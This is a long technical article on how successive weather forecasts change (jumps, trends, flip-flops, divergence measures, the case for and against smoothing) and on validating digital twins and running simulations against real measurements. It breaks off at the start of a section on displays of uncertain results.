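*Jumpiness*, a page in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) guide for forecasters, describes three patterns in successive forecasts for the same moment. A *jump* is a sudden change in the forecast value. In a *trend*, the forecasts keep moving in one direction. In a *flip-flop*, they alternate between higher and lower values.

Three successive forecasts form either a trend, with both changes in the same direction, or a flip-flop, with the second change reversing the first, unless two of them are identical. ECMWF finds that each pattern occurs in about half of all cases, which is what we would expect if one revision didn't help predict the next. If the forecasts differed only in their random numbers, the middle one would be the highest or lowest two times in three, so two thirds of the triples would be flip-flops. Staff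 who log their own forecasts can count the flip-flops as a quick check for sampling noise.

In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson measured changes over a whole map by taking the average difference between two forecasts issued 12 hours apart. They divided it by the average of the two maps' standard deviations to compare calm maps with varied ones. They counted a change as a jump if it exceeded half the typical change over the period. This is a low threshold, because about 62 in 100 changes would count as jumps if the changes followed a bell curve.

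That index compares single maps, such as the ensemble average, so it misses changes in the range of outcomes. *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger, 2020) introduced a measure that uses every run. The *divergence* between two ensembles is the average distance between a run of one and a run of the other, minus half the average distance between runs within each ensemble.

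Suppose one ensemble has two runs, with tides of 280 and 300 centimetres, and the next has two runs with tides of 290 and 310. The distance between a run in one ensemble and a run in the other averages 15 centimetres. Within each ensemble the average distance is 10, counting each run's zero distance from itself. The divergence subtracts half of each within-ensemble average, so it is 15 − 5 − 5, or 5 centimetres. If both tides in the second ensemble had been 290, the ensemble average would not have changed, but the divergence would still be 5 because the range would have narrowed. Identical ensembles have a divergence of zero.

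A large average divergence can come from a trend or from flip-flops. To tell them apart, Richardson's method divides the divergence between the first and last forecasts by the number of updates and subtracts the result from the average. The remainder is the *divergence index*. For single forecasts, the divergence is the difference between them, so ECMWF's examples of the three patterns show how the index behaves.

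| Pattern | Successive forecasts (°C) | Average change | Divergence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 17, 16, 15, 22 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Trend | 18, 16, 16, 15, 14 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Flip-flop | 17, 13, 16, 12, 18 | 4.25 | 4.0 |

### A steady forecast is not a safer one

Zsótér and colleagues studied the ECMWF and UK Met Office ensembles from February 2007 to August 2009. They sorted ECMWF's forecasts over three summers by the number of jumps in a row, from none to three. The error of the latest forecast depended only weakly on the number of jumps, but it grew clearly with the spread of the ensemble.

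Richardson, Cloke and colleagues found much the same for storms in *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks* (2024). They used all named Atlantic cyclones from 2019 to 2021 with enough forecasts from ECMWF, the Met Office and the American weather service, and measured how far each forecast lay to the side of the storm's actual path. The table gives the correlation of this error with two things a user could see beforehand, for forecasts three to four and a half days ahead.

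| Ensemble | Correlation of error with the latest change | Correlation of error with spread |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Met Office | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.47 |
| American | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.27 to 0.44 |

The link looks stronger over a whole sequence of forecasts, where the average divergence had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.67 with the average error. Part of that correlation is built in, since a sequence that starts far from the truth has large errors and also has a long way to move. The divergence index, which removes the overall shift, had correlations of −0.30, −0.01 and −0.30 with the error. Storms whose forecasts swung back and forth were no harder to forecast than the others.

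ECMWF reports that, for temperature forecasts at Heathrow, the correlation between a forecast's latest change and its error is low at short lead times and approaches 0.5 as the lead time grows. Even a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation in the error.

Spread is a better guide than steadiness between runs, but it can also mislead. For midnight on 8 December 2016 in Paris, the first ECMWF ensembles forecast about 5 or 6°C, with a range of 8 to 10 degrees either way. Ten and a half days ahead, the forecast dropped to around −2°C and the range shrank to 3 or 4 degrees. Three days later, the forecast returned to 6°C with the wide range. A forecaster who trusted the narrow range would have been confident of frost.

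### How far a cyclone forecast usually moves

An operator who knows the usual size of a change can tell whether the latest one is unusual. Richardson and colleagues found that the average position of the ensemble for a cyclone five days away shifts sideways by about 80 to 90 kilometres when the next forecast arrives 12 hours later. For a cyclone three days away, the expected shift is about 50 kilometres. The figures were similar at all three centres. An overnight shift of 70 kilometres along the coast in a landfall forecast five days ahead is therefore not unusual.

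The expected divergence between the full ensembles is much smaller, 20 to 25 kilometres at five days and 10 to 15 at three. The average can move a long way while the two ranges mostly overlap, so a display that shows only a central track exaggerates the change.

The same data also help show whether the movement was justified. On average, the divergence between one ensemble and the next roughly equalled the fall in the error score. This held for ECMWF's ensemble at every lead time and for the other two at short lead times. This resembles the balance that Augenblick and Rabin proved for sound probabilities, which suggests that random noise did not cause most of the movement.

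Forecasts for individual storms could still jump a lot between runs. Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana on 27 August 2020. Between 22 and 24 August, successive ECMWF ensembles alternated between the western and the central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall. The Met Office and American ensembles did not. This was typical of the three seasons, in which the jumpiest cases for one centre were seldom extreme for another. If the atmosphere or missing observations had caused the jumps, all three centres' forecasts should have jumped at the same time. Richardson and colleagues therefore suspect sampling noise or faults in the individual systems.

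One such fault is too little spread in an ensemble, so that each new ensemble tends to fall outside the range of the previous one. In September 2020 the American service added runs to its system and widened the spread. Its forecasts had clearly been the jumpiest of the three, but after the upgrade they were about as jumpy as the others. A Met Office upgrade in December 2019 had a similar effect.

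In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson (2024) looked for other causes of jumps in forecasts of where new storms would form. A simple calculation showed that the jumpiest cases changed more than a well-built ensemble of 50 runs should, so sampling noise was not the main cause. One suspected cause was a systematic difference between the starting conditions at midnight and at noon, which can make a forecast alternate twice a day without any change in the weather.

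In the 2020 study of pressure patterns over the Atlantic and Europe, ECMWF's largest jumps tended to come in forecasts for seven to nine days ahead. Jumps are smaller at very long lead times because forecasts then resemble the ordinary range of weather for the season, so one looks much like the next. They are smaller at short lead times because little uncertainty remains.

A jump in one centre's forecast that the others don't share is only weak evidence of an artefact. In December 2012, ECMWF's forecast for Belgrade on Christmas Day jumped from cold to warm between the forecasts made six and five days ahead. Hewson (2017), in *Forecast Jumpiness*, a set of ECMWF training slides, used this case to point out that a big jump may mean the system is reaching the right answer sooner.

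### What the earlier forecasts are worth

The newest forecast is the best on average, but often not in a particular case. ECMWF compared forecasts of air pressure over northern Europe from October 2009 to September 2010 with those issued 12 or 24 hours earlier. The older forecast was better about 15% of the time two days ahead and about 40% of the time six days ahead. Nobody knew beforehand which cases these would be, so the figures don't justify going back to yesterday's forecast whenever today's looks odd.

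Earlier forecasts can still add information. ECMWF also looked at three consecutive single forecasts for Volkel in the Netherlands from 2007 to 2010 and counted how often more than 2 millimetres of rain fell on the day being forecast. R means the forecast had that much rain, and a dash means it did not.

| 108 hours ahead | 96 hours ahead | 84 hours ahead | Rain fell | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
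| – | – | – | 6% | 598 |
| R | – | – | 15% | 66 |
| – | R | – | 22% | 46 |
| – | – | R | 36% | 59 |
| R | R | – | 30% | 43 |
| R | – | R | 44% | 27 |
| – | R | R | 47% | 43 |
| R | R | R | 74% | 157 |

When the latest forecast had rain, rain followed in about 59% of cases. The figure was 36% when neither of the two earlier forecasts had rain and 74% when both did. Agreement between single runs is informative because the runs act as a small ensemble, so it adds less for a user who already has 50 runs and their spread.

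The flip-flop R, –, R did about as well as the steadier-looking –, R, R. ECMWF explains that forecasts further apart in time share fewer errors, so their agreement is stronger evidence. But the table has only 27 and 43 cases of the two patterns, so the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, and either pattern might be better by 20 points.

Forecasters have long used a rule that if successive forecasts for one day get steadily colder, the actual temperature will be even lower than the latest forecast. Such rules are hard to test because forecasting centres keep changing their models. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, avoided this problem by running one unchanged model over 23 winters, which gave 2,070 days of temperature forecasts for the air about a kilometre and a half up. Extrapolating the trend had little value, and the amount of disagreement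 between successive forecasts was only a weak guide to their accuracy.

Extending a trend from one run to the next may once have worked. Hewson notes that older systems responded more slowly to new observations and were sometimes still catching up, so a trend could continue. Nordhaus found the same positive correlation between revisions in economic forecasts. Methods of taking in observations have since improved, and Hewson advises forecasters to avoid even phrases that suggest a trend to customers. A simulation that responds more slowly to new observations, in a hospital or on a power grid, might still have trends worth extending, but this would have to be checked in its own archive.

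### The dispute over smoothing

Some forecasters deliberately smooth out the changes between the forecasts they publish. One told Nordhaus that more accurate but jumpy forecasts "would drive his customers crazy". ECMWF states that always following the latest forecast minimises error over a long period, but that reducing a large jump can be the most appropriate course.

ECMWF argues for damping the changes between published forecasts because customers act on them, sometimes taking precautions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and may stop believing a forecast that swings about. It accepts that accuracy will suffer and calls this "psychology not statistics". The loss need not be large. For a cyclone five days ahead, the average sideways error of ECMWF's mean track is about 175 kilometres, and the next update moves the track by about 80. If the forecasts are sound, the updated track has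 an error of about 156 kilometres. Publishing only half of the shift raises that error to about 161 kilometres, an increase of 3%.

The same figures also support a case against damping, because the lost accuracy, though small on average, is greatest on days with large, justified changes. In the barrier example, closing is worthwhile when the probability of overtopping exceeds 15%. If the probability rises from 5% to 21% and the forecaster publishes half of the rise, the crew sees 13% and leaves the barrier as it is. ECMWF itself warns that the next forecast may move further in the same direction, leaving the forecaster to catch up. For the rainstorm at Žaga in Slovenia in April 2017, four fairly similar forecasts were followed by a much wetter one two and a half days ahead. According to ECMWF's guide, a forecaster would have been unwise to dismiss it as too big a jump to believe.

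In a 2011 study that Richardson and colleagues cite, McLay used a simple decision model to weigh three faults in a series of probability forecasts: "sneaks", "phantoms" and volatility. Sneaks are events that the forecasts pick up only late, and phantoms are predicted events that never happen. Each fault causes a different problem at the barrier. A sneak may appear after 16:00, when the crew can no longer close the barrier in time. A phantom makes them shut the port unnecessarily. Volatility makes them call in staff, send them home and call them back. Damping reduces the disruption from volatility and may soften a phantom, but it makes sneaks more likely.

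Much of the dispute about smoothing depends on how much noise the latest change contains. Suppose the newest temperature forecast has a typical error of 3.0 degrees and the previous one 3.3. If the newest forecast makes full use of the available information, the correlation between the two errors is 3.0/3.3, or 0.91, and the older forecast should get no weight. If each run adds random errors of its own and the correlation is only 0.7, the best mixture gives the older forecast a weight of 34%, and this smoothing lowers the error to about 2.9 degrees.

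In an exercise from ECMWF's training courses, students received several successive single-run forecasts and had to settle on a temperature. ECMWF rates the efficiency of a weighted average that favours the latest forecasts as moderate to high, using the latest forecast alone as moderate to poor, following the trend as poor, and returning to the previous forecast because the latest seemed unlikely as very poor. So the latest forecast is the better choice when picking a single forecast, but not necessarily better than a good mixture of them.

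### Ensemble means, pooled ensembles and combined models

Averaging the runs of an ensemble removes much of the noise without using any old data. In the records that Zsótér and colleagues examined, the ensemble average jumped about as often as the *control run*, which starts from the best estimate of the present weather, but it made fewer flip-flops, especially in forecasts several days ahead. At short lead times the two move together, because the other runs start on either side of the control and have not yet drifted far from it. ECMWF warns that averaging also weakens sharp contrasts and hides small, violent features such as the narrow jets of wind in some storms. For a flood barrier, where only the highest tides matter, the average level is a poor substitute for the share of runs in which the water rises above the crest.

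Staff can also pool the last two or three ensembles into one, which forecasters call a *lagged ensemble*. The Met Office already builds its ensemble this way. Pooling three ensembles of equal size cuts the sampling noise in the displayed figure to 58% of its former level. It cuts the noise in each step between displays to a third, because two of the three ensembles stay the same from one display to the next, so the figure will look steadier than its accuracy justifies. The figure will also lag behind real changes. If the probability of overtopping really goes from 12% to 40%, the pooled display shows 21%, then 31%, and reaches 40% only at the third update.

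Combining ensembles from different centres avoids that delay. The centres' jumpiest cases seldom coincide, so a jump in one centre's forecast should partly disappear in the combination. Richardson and colleagues recommend considering this approach and cite several studies in which it improved cyclone forecasts, but they had not yet measured its effect on jumpiness. Outside weather forecasting, the approach is often unavailable because few hospitals or barriers have three independent simulations.

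### Scoring accuracy and stability together

Researchers who forecast demand for shops and factories face the same problem, and some now train their models to produce forecasts that change less between updates. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, show why with a hypothetical newsvendor who orders stock three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, at rising cost. Two forecasters are equally accurate at each stage, but the second one's forecasts change three times as much because its errors switch between too high and too low as they shrink, while the first one's errors stay on the same side of the true value.

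Over 10,000 simulated periods, the newsvendor earned 0.8% to 3.5% more with the stable forecaster, depending on the profit margin and the ordering strategy. Waiting until the last stage to order removed the difference in profit between the two forecasters. It also reduced profit by about 7% at the high margin and 18% at the low one, compared with ordering early on the unstable forecasts. These percentages depend on the prices in the example, but they show that a user can lose more by refusing to act on a changeable forecast than by acting on it.

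Their method trains a neural network to minimise its forecast error plus a penalty for changes between successive forecasts. The penalty can target one part of the range, such as the highest values. On two real datasets, the method reduced instability without much loss of accuracy.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) trained a standard statistical model on hourly data from a forecasting competition, using a score that combined accuracy and stability. Forecasts for the same hour varied 15.8% less than with ordinary training. The squared error of forecasts one step ahead rose by 3.9%, but errors fell from three steps ahead onward, by up to about 6% at nine to twelve steps. This suggests that the ordinary model reacted too strongly to the latest observation.

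Retraining a model may also change its forecast for the same inputs, which is the same kind of artefact as the overnight upgrade in the barrier example. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) compared ten forecasting models on three large collections of mostly retail data and found that retraining them less often left forecasts equally stable or more stable.

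All three studies used business or general-purpose data, in which a missed turning point is seldom dangerous. A penalty on change also applies to real changes as well as noise, so too strong a penalty makes a forecast slow to show a real change.

### Learned weather models

Since 2022, weather centres have increasingly adopted models that learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics step by step. These models need much less computing power, so a centre could run far larger ensembles. Going from 50 runs to 1,000 would cut the standard error of a 12% probability from 4.6 percentage points to 1.0. It would not prevent jumps caused by too little spread or faulty starting conditions.

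The German weather service has used one such model, AICON, operationally since March 2026, alongside its physics model, ICON. In *AICON*, Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared the two with a flip-flop index, which adds up every increase in distance from the final value between one forecast and the next. In April 2026, AICON scored significantly lower than ICON for wind, humidity, pressure and rain at every lead time, both inside and outside the tropics.

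That comparison covers one month of single runs, so it doesn't show how a large learned ensemble would behave. Some of the steadiness may also come from AICON's smoother maps, which have less fine detail to change between runs. In forecasts for Typhoon Sinlaku that same month, ICON underestimated the storm's strength, and AICON underestimated it more. Steadier forecasts are also not always more accurate. AICON's pressure forecasts flip-flopped less than ICON's, but over the preceding year they were less accurate beyond about two days.

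AICON also has artefacts of its own. After about 72 hours, it begins to produce unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coastlines, always the same ones. An index of jumpiness cannot detect this because the false rain appears in run after run. An early version of ECMWF's learned model had a similar problem, which its developers fixed by giving soil moisture less weight in training. AICON's pressure maps also become noisier at small scales as the forecast proceeds, which its developers have not yet corrected. *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, a 2025 study of models that feed each forecast back in as the next starting point, found that errors grow with lead time and that the forecasts lose their physical consistency in three ways.

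A map from a learned model can look like ordinary weather even when its input is meaningless. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), researchers started a learned model from random numbers instead of measurements, and it produced coherent pressure patterns within 84 simulated hours. Operators therefore need a separate check on the inputs, because a failed data feed may not produce a strange-looking map.

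### What the archives leave out

ECMWF recommends damping because it expects customers to take the right action more often if forecasts jump less. An archive of forecasts and weather can be used to measure how much accuracy damping loses, but it doesn't record what customers did. Göcke and colleagues similarly write that users may find a consistent forecast more trustworthy, but the flip-flop index measures only the forecasts. The German service's forecasters assessed AICON almost daily before it went into full operation and judged it useful, but they gave general impressions rather than measurements. The records of Hurricane Laura contain every landfall that the ensembles predicted, but they don't show whether anyone on the Gulf coast delayed leaving because the forecasts kept changing.

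## Comparing a running simulation with the system it models

Staff whose simulation receives a steady stream of measurements can check its forecasts while they still rely on them, whereas researchers who study archives compare forecasts with the weather months or years later. If the simulation forecast a water level of 2.40 metres for three o'clock and the gauge shows 2.70, the simulation or the gauge may be wrong, the estuary may have changed, or conditions may have been unusual. Staff need many comparisons to tell a chance error from a lasting mismatch, and other evidence to find the cause.

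### From symbiotic simulation to digital twins

In *Symbiotic Simulation System* (2018), Onggo, Mustafee and colleagues trace the idea of coupling a running simulation to a real system back to a 1998 paper by Davis, who called it online simulation. The name *symbiotic simulation* came from a 2002 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany and borrows from biology, where two species live together to their mutual benefit. In 2008 Aydt and colleagues loosened the definition so that only one partner has to benefit. They described five types, which control the real system, advise a person who controls it, make forecasts, test which of several models fits best, or detect anomalies.

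To detect anomalies, software compares the physical system with a single reference model running beside it in real time. *An Agent-Based Framework for Problem Solving in Symbiotic Simulation Systems* (Aydt, 2011) lists structural damage and disruptions on a factory floor among the anomalies this comparison can detect. *Linking Symbiotic Simulation to Enterprise Systems* (Tjahjono and Jiang, 2015) describes a simulation connected to the records of a Chinese factory that makes aircraft tubes. The design treats any discrepancy beyond a set tolerance as an anomaly. In the trial, though, pressing a button both made a cutting machine break down and set off the alert, so the trial couldn't show whether the comparison would have caught the breakdown.

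Most engineers now use the term "digital twin", but definitions vary. The strictest require an "ultra-realistic" simulation built from the best available physical models. In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) prefer a less demanding definition with three parts: a model of the object, a growing set of data about it, and a way of adjusting the model to the data. They also hold that a model is valid only for a stated purpose, within a stated range of conditions and to a stated accuracy. An estuary model that is good enough for scheduling ships may be too coarse for deciding whether to close a barrier.

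Engineers traditionally validate a model before they start using it. The physical system keeps changing after that, through wear, repairs and mistakes, so they need to keep checking the model, a practice called *continuous validation*. Lucio, Miranda and colleagues report in *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that few studies do this automatically, and most rely on manual inspection or fixed indicators.

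### Why one bad outcome proves nothing

Suppose the simulation gives a 5% chance that tonight's tide will pass 3.10 metres, and the tide does pass it. If the simulation is sound, that will happen on one such evening in twenty, so the high tide alone is no reason to distrust it. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023), in *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins*, make the same point about decisions. A fire service can use a perfectly accurate simulation, choose the best possible action and still get a bad result. A good result doesn't show that the simulation is sound either, because a faulty one will often come close to the real outcome by luck.

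They compare the problem to quality control in a factory, where an inspector has to notice a machine going out of adjustment without reacting to every small variation. But a factory makes the same part each time, while a barrier crew faces a different tide every evening. A miss of 20 centimetres is ordinary when the runs have a spread of 25 centimetres but alarming when the spread is 5. Anyone pooling the misses has to put them on a common scale first.

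### The uniformity test

Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's method uses the simulation itself to supply that scale.

1. At each decision, staff save the state of the system and the action that they chose.
2. They simulate that action many times from the saved state, with fresh random numbers.
3. Once they know the real outcome, they count the share of runs that came out at or below it. This share is the outcome's *position*, a number between 0 and 1.
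4. After many decisions, they test whether the positions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the real outcome comes from the same distribution as the runs, it is equally likely to take any rank among them. A tenth of all outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their runs, another tenth in the next, and so on. This holds on both calm and stormy nights, so staff can pool the ranks from all of them. Wilkinson and Ferro's test of forecast sequences uses the same property when it ranks the actual tide within the last forecast.

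The runs in step 2 must be separate from the runs staff used to choose the action. An action may have looked best partly because of favourable random numbers, and reusing those runs would make the real outcome look disappointing. The runs must also include the action staff actually took. For storm Pia, staff would have to simulate closed gates at Rotterdam, because comparing the measured water level with the open-gate forecast would show a false mismatch.

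Here is an invented example with five high tides. The simulated peaks follow a bell curve each time.

| Tide | Middle of the runs (cm) | Spread (cm) | Actual peak (cm) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 20 | 216 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 250 | 25 | 272 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 190 | 8 | 191 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 305 | 20 | 335 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 230 | 14 | 239 | 0.74 |

No single tide is unusual. Even the fourth, which came in 30 centimetres above the middle of its runs, was within their range, in the highest tenth. But all five positions are above one half. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* measures the largest gap between the share of positions that fall below some value and the share that should. Here no position lies below 0.55, where a sound simulation would put 55% of them, so the gap is 0.55. With five outcomes, chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5%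 limit for significance.

If a sixth tide falls at 0.70, the gap stays at 0.55, but with six outcomes such a gap would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100. The analyst now has evidence that the simulation runs too low. An analyst who repeats the test after every tide needs a stricter limit, for the same reason that a crew comparing forecasts every hour does.

The pattern of positions also helps to show the kind of mismatch. Positions clustered near 1 mean that the real values tend to be higher than the simulated ones. If they cluster around the middle, the runs are too widely spread, and if they cluster at both ends, the spread is too narrow.

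### How many outcomes it takes

Rhodes-Leader and Nelson tried the method on an artificial system in which they could set the mismatch. They simulated 1,000 series of 100 decisions and compared three tests: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test; the *Anderson–Darling test*, which gives more weight to positions near 0 and 1; and a *control chart*, which raises an alarm if any position is extremely close to either end (after 100 decisions, within 0.00025 of 0 or 1). The table gives the share of series in which each test had found a mismatch by the hundredth decision.

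| Mismatch | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | Control chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Average shifted, variance unchanged | 39% | 63% | 29% |
| Real variance 46% smaller than simulated | 29% | 57% | 0.1% |
| Real variance 91% larger than simulated | 45% | 91% | 71% |

The shift in the second row is the largest tested, but only about a tenth of the ordinary variation in outcomes. The Anderson–Darling test detected it in 12% of series after ten decisions, 37% after 50 and 63% after 100, so a small, steady error can easily go undetected for a hundred decisions. The control chart is almost useless when reality varies less than the simulation, because hardly any outcomes land near the ends. When reality varies much more than the simulation, the chart is the quickest of the three methods, detecting the difference in 36% of series after ten decisions, against 26% for Anderson–Darling.

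The Anderson–Darling test needed 10,000 runs per decision to keep its false alarm rate close to the intended 5%, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed only 100. This is probably because the Anderson–Darling formula takes the logarithm of each position and of its distance from 1, which makes the result infinite if an outcome lies outside all the runs. With 100 runs, a sound simulation has an 86% chance of at least one such outcome in 100 decisions. With 10,000 runs, the chance is 2%. Staff can do these runs between decisions or on another machine, so they don't have to find the computing time during a storm.

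Rhodes-Leader and Nelson ran a more realistic experiment in a simulated city with ten fire stations and five engines at each. When a major incident ties up several engines, the service uses a digital twin to decide which two other engines to move, so that as many calls as possible get a response within 15 minutes. They then altered the traffic lights in one district, which delayed some journeys by up to four minutes, without updating the twin. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling tests each detected the mismatch within 40 decisions in 92 of 100 trials, but the control chart did poorly.

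Collecting 40 decisions may take a long time. A city with one major incident a month would need more than three years. A tidal barrier on a coast with two high tides a day would have 40 outcomes in about 20 days, but neighbouring tides share the same weather, and the method assumes that decisions are independent. Detection also slows considerably if the simulation starts out sound and goes wrong later, because the earlier, good outcomes weaken the evidence of a fault. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson suggest testing only a fixed number of the most recent decisions. That would make the test react sooner to a new fault, but leave fewer outcomes for detecting a small one.

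Staff also have to choose an outcome they can observe soon. An airline that uses a simulation to recover from disruption knows its delays by the end of the day, but compensation claims may take weeks to come in.

A simulation that is wrong by the same amount for every option will still rank the options correctly. For example, the fire service's simulation might put the share of calls reached within 15 minutes three percentage points too low, whichever engines move. A barrier crew has less room for this kind of error because it compares the forecast with a fixed crest.

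### Comparing every reading

The uniformity test uses one outcome per decision. A machine with sensors produces thousands of readings in a single operation, which allows a much faster comparison. Mertens and Denil tried this with a scale model of a port crane, about 50 by 70 centimetres, that lifts a small container, carries it sideways and lowers it. For each lift, the simulation receives the same planned movement as the physical crane. Software compares the simulated position, speed and swing angle with the measured ones, using five measures of disagreement. They set the limit for each measure at the highest value it reached in ten normal lifts.

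That limit is easy to set but produces false alarms. If normal lifts vary independently, the eleventh has about a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the highest of the first ten on each measure. Mertens and Denil acknowledge there is no ready-made way to choose a limit.

The researchers wanted to imitate worn bearings, which slow the crane down. They could not tighten the screws and then restore them exactly, so they left the crane alone and raised the top speed in the simulation by 2% to 20%. The average relative error in position exceeded its limit for faults of 2% and above, and the root-mean-square error in position did so for faults of 10% and above. One of the five measures stayed around or below its limit even for large faults. All five had worked in an earlier, fully simulated trial in which the rope was the wrong length. The two trials are not directly comparable, because they used different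 faults and changing the speed also changed the path that the crane planned. Still, a measure chosen because it works on simulated faults may perform differently on the real system.

A monitor can use a learned model instead of equations written by an engineer. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used a *world model*, a program that learns from experience to predict what will happen next. Developers use such models to train robot controllers and usually discard them afterwards. Domberg and Schildbach kept theirs running, had it predict 16 steps ahead at every moment, and measured the difference between its predictions and what happened.

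In one test, researchers increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, which fell to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. In another, they hit a real 600-gram drone with a broomstick. The error peaked immediately and returned to its earlier level once the drone had steadied itself.

Monitoring variables separately can catch faults that an average error hides, and it gives staff a place to start looking. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of a simulated robot arm's elbow joint, the overall error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had already reached 1.5 earlier in the same test, while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. Any fixed limit high enough to ignore the normal pick-up would have missed the defect. The prediction of the elbow's speed, however, went visibly wrong exactly when the gear changed. They found that local faults tend to disturb a few connected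 variables, while a change such as stronger gravity causes small errors in many.

### Which side is wrong

All of these methods detect disagreement, but none can establish its cause unaided. Aydt notes that an anomaly in symbiotic simulation may come from abnormal behaviour of the physical system or from an inaccurate model, and staff have to find out which by other means. Mertens and Denil acknowledge that if a gust of wind moved the container, their method could detect that something was wrong but could not attribute it to the gust. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a prediction error does not necessarily mean danger.

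In a control room, the main possible causes of a mismatch between simulation and measurements are a *sensor fault*, *model drift* and a real change. Model drift is a mismatch that grows as the system moves away from the values used in the simulation, for instance when silt slowly makes an estuary shallower. The system has changed in this case too, but drift calls for an updated model, while a failed pump calls for a repair crew. A mismatch can also occur when the model and sensors are fine but the simulation received a poor weather forecast.

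A twin and the real system exchange data, which makes the diagnosis harder. Gao, Park and Easwaran (2021), in *An Anomaly Detection Framework for Digital Twin Driven Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the two as so intertwined that the whole has to withstand various disturbances. At a barrier, the exchange can hide a fault. If weed makes a gauge read 30 centimetres too high and the simulation takes its starting level from that gauge, the simulated tide will also be too high and will match the gauge. Staff should keep at least one gauge out of the data feed for an independent comparison.

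Three checks separate most of the causes.

If two neighbouring gauges disagree, one of them is probably faulty. If they agree, a fault in a single instrument is unlikely, though both could still be wrong if they share a power supply or technicians calibrated them against the same faulty reference.

To run a replay, staff start the simulation from a past state and feed it the recorded wind, river flow and gate positions. If the replay matches the gauges, the original error came from the inputs. Aydt notes that a replay can run as fast as the computer allows, but that a model chosen to fit old data may be out of date by the time staff use it.

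An optimisation program re-estimates the model's parameters by searching for the values that bring the simulation closest to the measurements. If a small, plausible adjustment restores agreement, the model has probably drifted. If no adjustment does, Mertens and Denil conclude that the structure of the system has changed and the model needs different equations.

In the invented cases below, the simulation gave 240 centimetres and the main gauge shows 270.

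| Second gauge (cm) | Replay with recorded wind (cm) | Re-estimated seabed friction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 | 240 | Not needed | Fault in the main gauge |
| 268 | 267 | Not needed | Poor wind forecast |
| 268 | 243 | A slightly lower value fits tonight and recent tides | Model drift |
| 268 | 243 | No plausible value fits | A change missing from the model, such as a sluice stuck open |

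Parameter estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. On Mertens and Denil's crane, the true top speed averaged 0.282 metres per second. Estimates from the 50 lifts with a mismatch averaged 0.294 when the search started from the planned speed, and 0.279 when it started from 90% of that speed. The individual estimates also scattered much more widely when the search started from the planned speed. Staff can rerun the search from several starting values to see how much the estimate depends on them.

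Re-estimation can also conceal a real fault. If worn bearings slow a crane, the program lowers the top speed in the simulation until it matches the crane again. The warning then disappears, although the bearings are still worn. The fitted value is useful evidence of such faults, so staff should log it and investigate any steady trend.

The duration of an error also helps identify its cause. A short, sharp error suggests an event, while a constant one suggests a fault in the model. Domberg and Schildbach's drone deviated briefly from its model's predictions after the blow from the broomstick, but its vertical speed lagged behind the prediction throughout the flight, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. Duration is only a rough guide, since a broken gauge can also produce a constant error.

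For harder cases, Aydt's classification includes simulations that search for an explanation. The staff or the software simulate several possible causes and keep the one that best reproduces the measurements. Aydt cites an emergency-response system that monitors mobile phone activity for unusual patterns. When it detects one, it simulates possible causes, such as a traffic accident, compares the results with incoming data, and uses the best match to forecast how the event will develop. The method can identify the correct cause only if it is among those simulated.

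In *Digital-twin co-evolution using continuous validation* (2023), Mertens and Denil note that a system which only repeats its routine may not produce the data that would show when its model has become invalid. They propose that the twin run validation experiments continuously. A barrier operates mostly in ordinary tides, when a model with a serious error in how it simulates storms could match every gauge for months. A test closure, which the operators may need to make anyway, would at least check the part of the model that describes the gates.

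### What an operator could see

The dashboard for Mertens and Denil's crane plots the planned, measured and simulated movements on one graph. Gauges below the graph show each measure of disagreement and change colour when a value passes its limit. Mertens and Denil tested how the measures respond to faults, but not how people read the dashboard.

A short record of recent predictions would be more useful to a barrier crew than a score. A display might say that, of the last 20 high tides, 9 fell in the middle half of the forecast range, 10 above it and 1 below. A sound simulation would average 10 in the middle half, 5 above and 5 below, and would put ten or more above only about once in 70 such records. The crew would then know that the simulation has been running low, which they could not learn from a figure such as "87% accurate". The display could also show, beside the record, whether the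 two gauges agree and how far off the latest replay was.

The record should separate calm tides from storm tides, because twenty good forecasts in quiet weather are little evidence that the forecast for tonight's surge is accurate. If the simulation has forecast only three storms since its last upgrade, the crew should see that number.

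## Experiments on displays of uncertain results

Mertens and Denil checked that their crane dashboard reacts to faults, but not how operators would interpret it. Other researchers have tested how people read charts of uncertain results. Most recruited untrained people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed them different charts of the same data, and compared their answers with the correct ones.

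### What the eye does with each display

If a simulation has produced 200 possible peak water levels for tonight's tide, how a viewer works out the chance that the water goes over the crest depends on the display.

| Display | What it draws | How a viewer finds the chance of overtopping |
|---|---|---|
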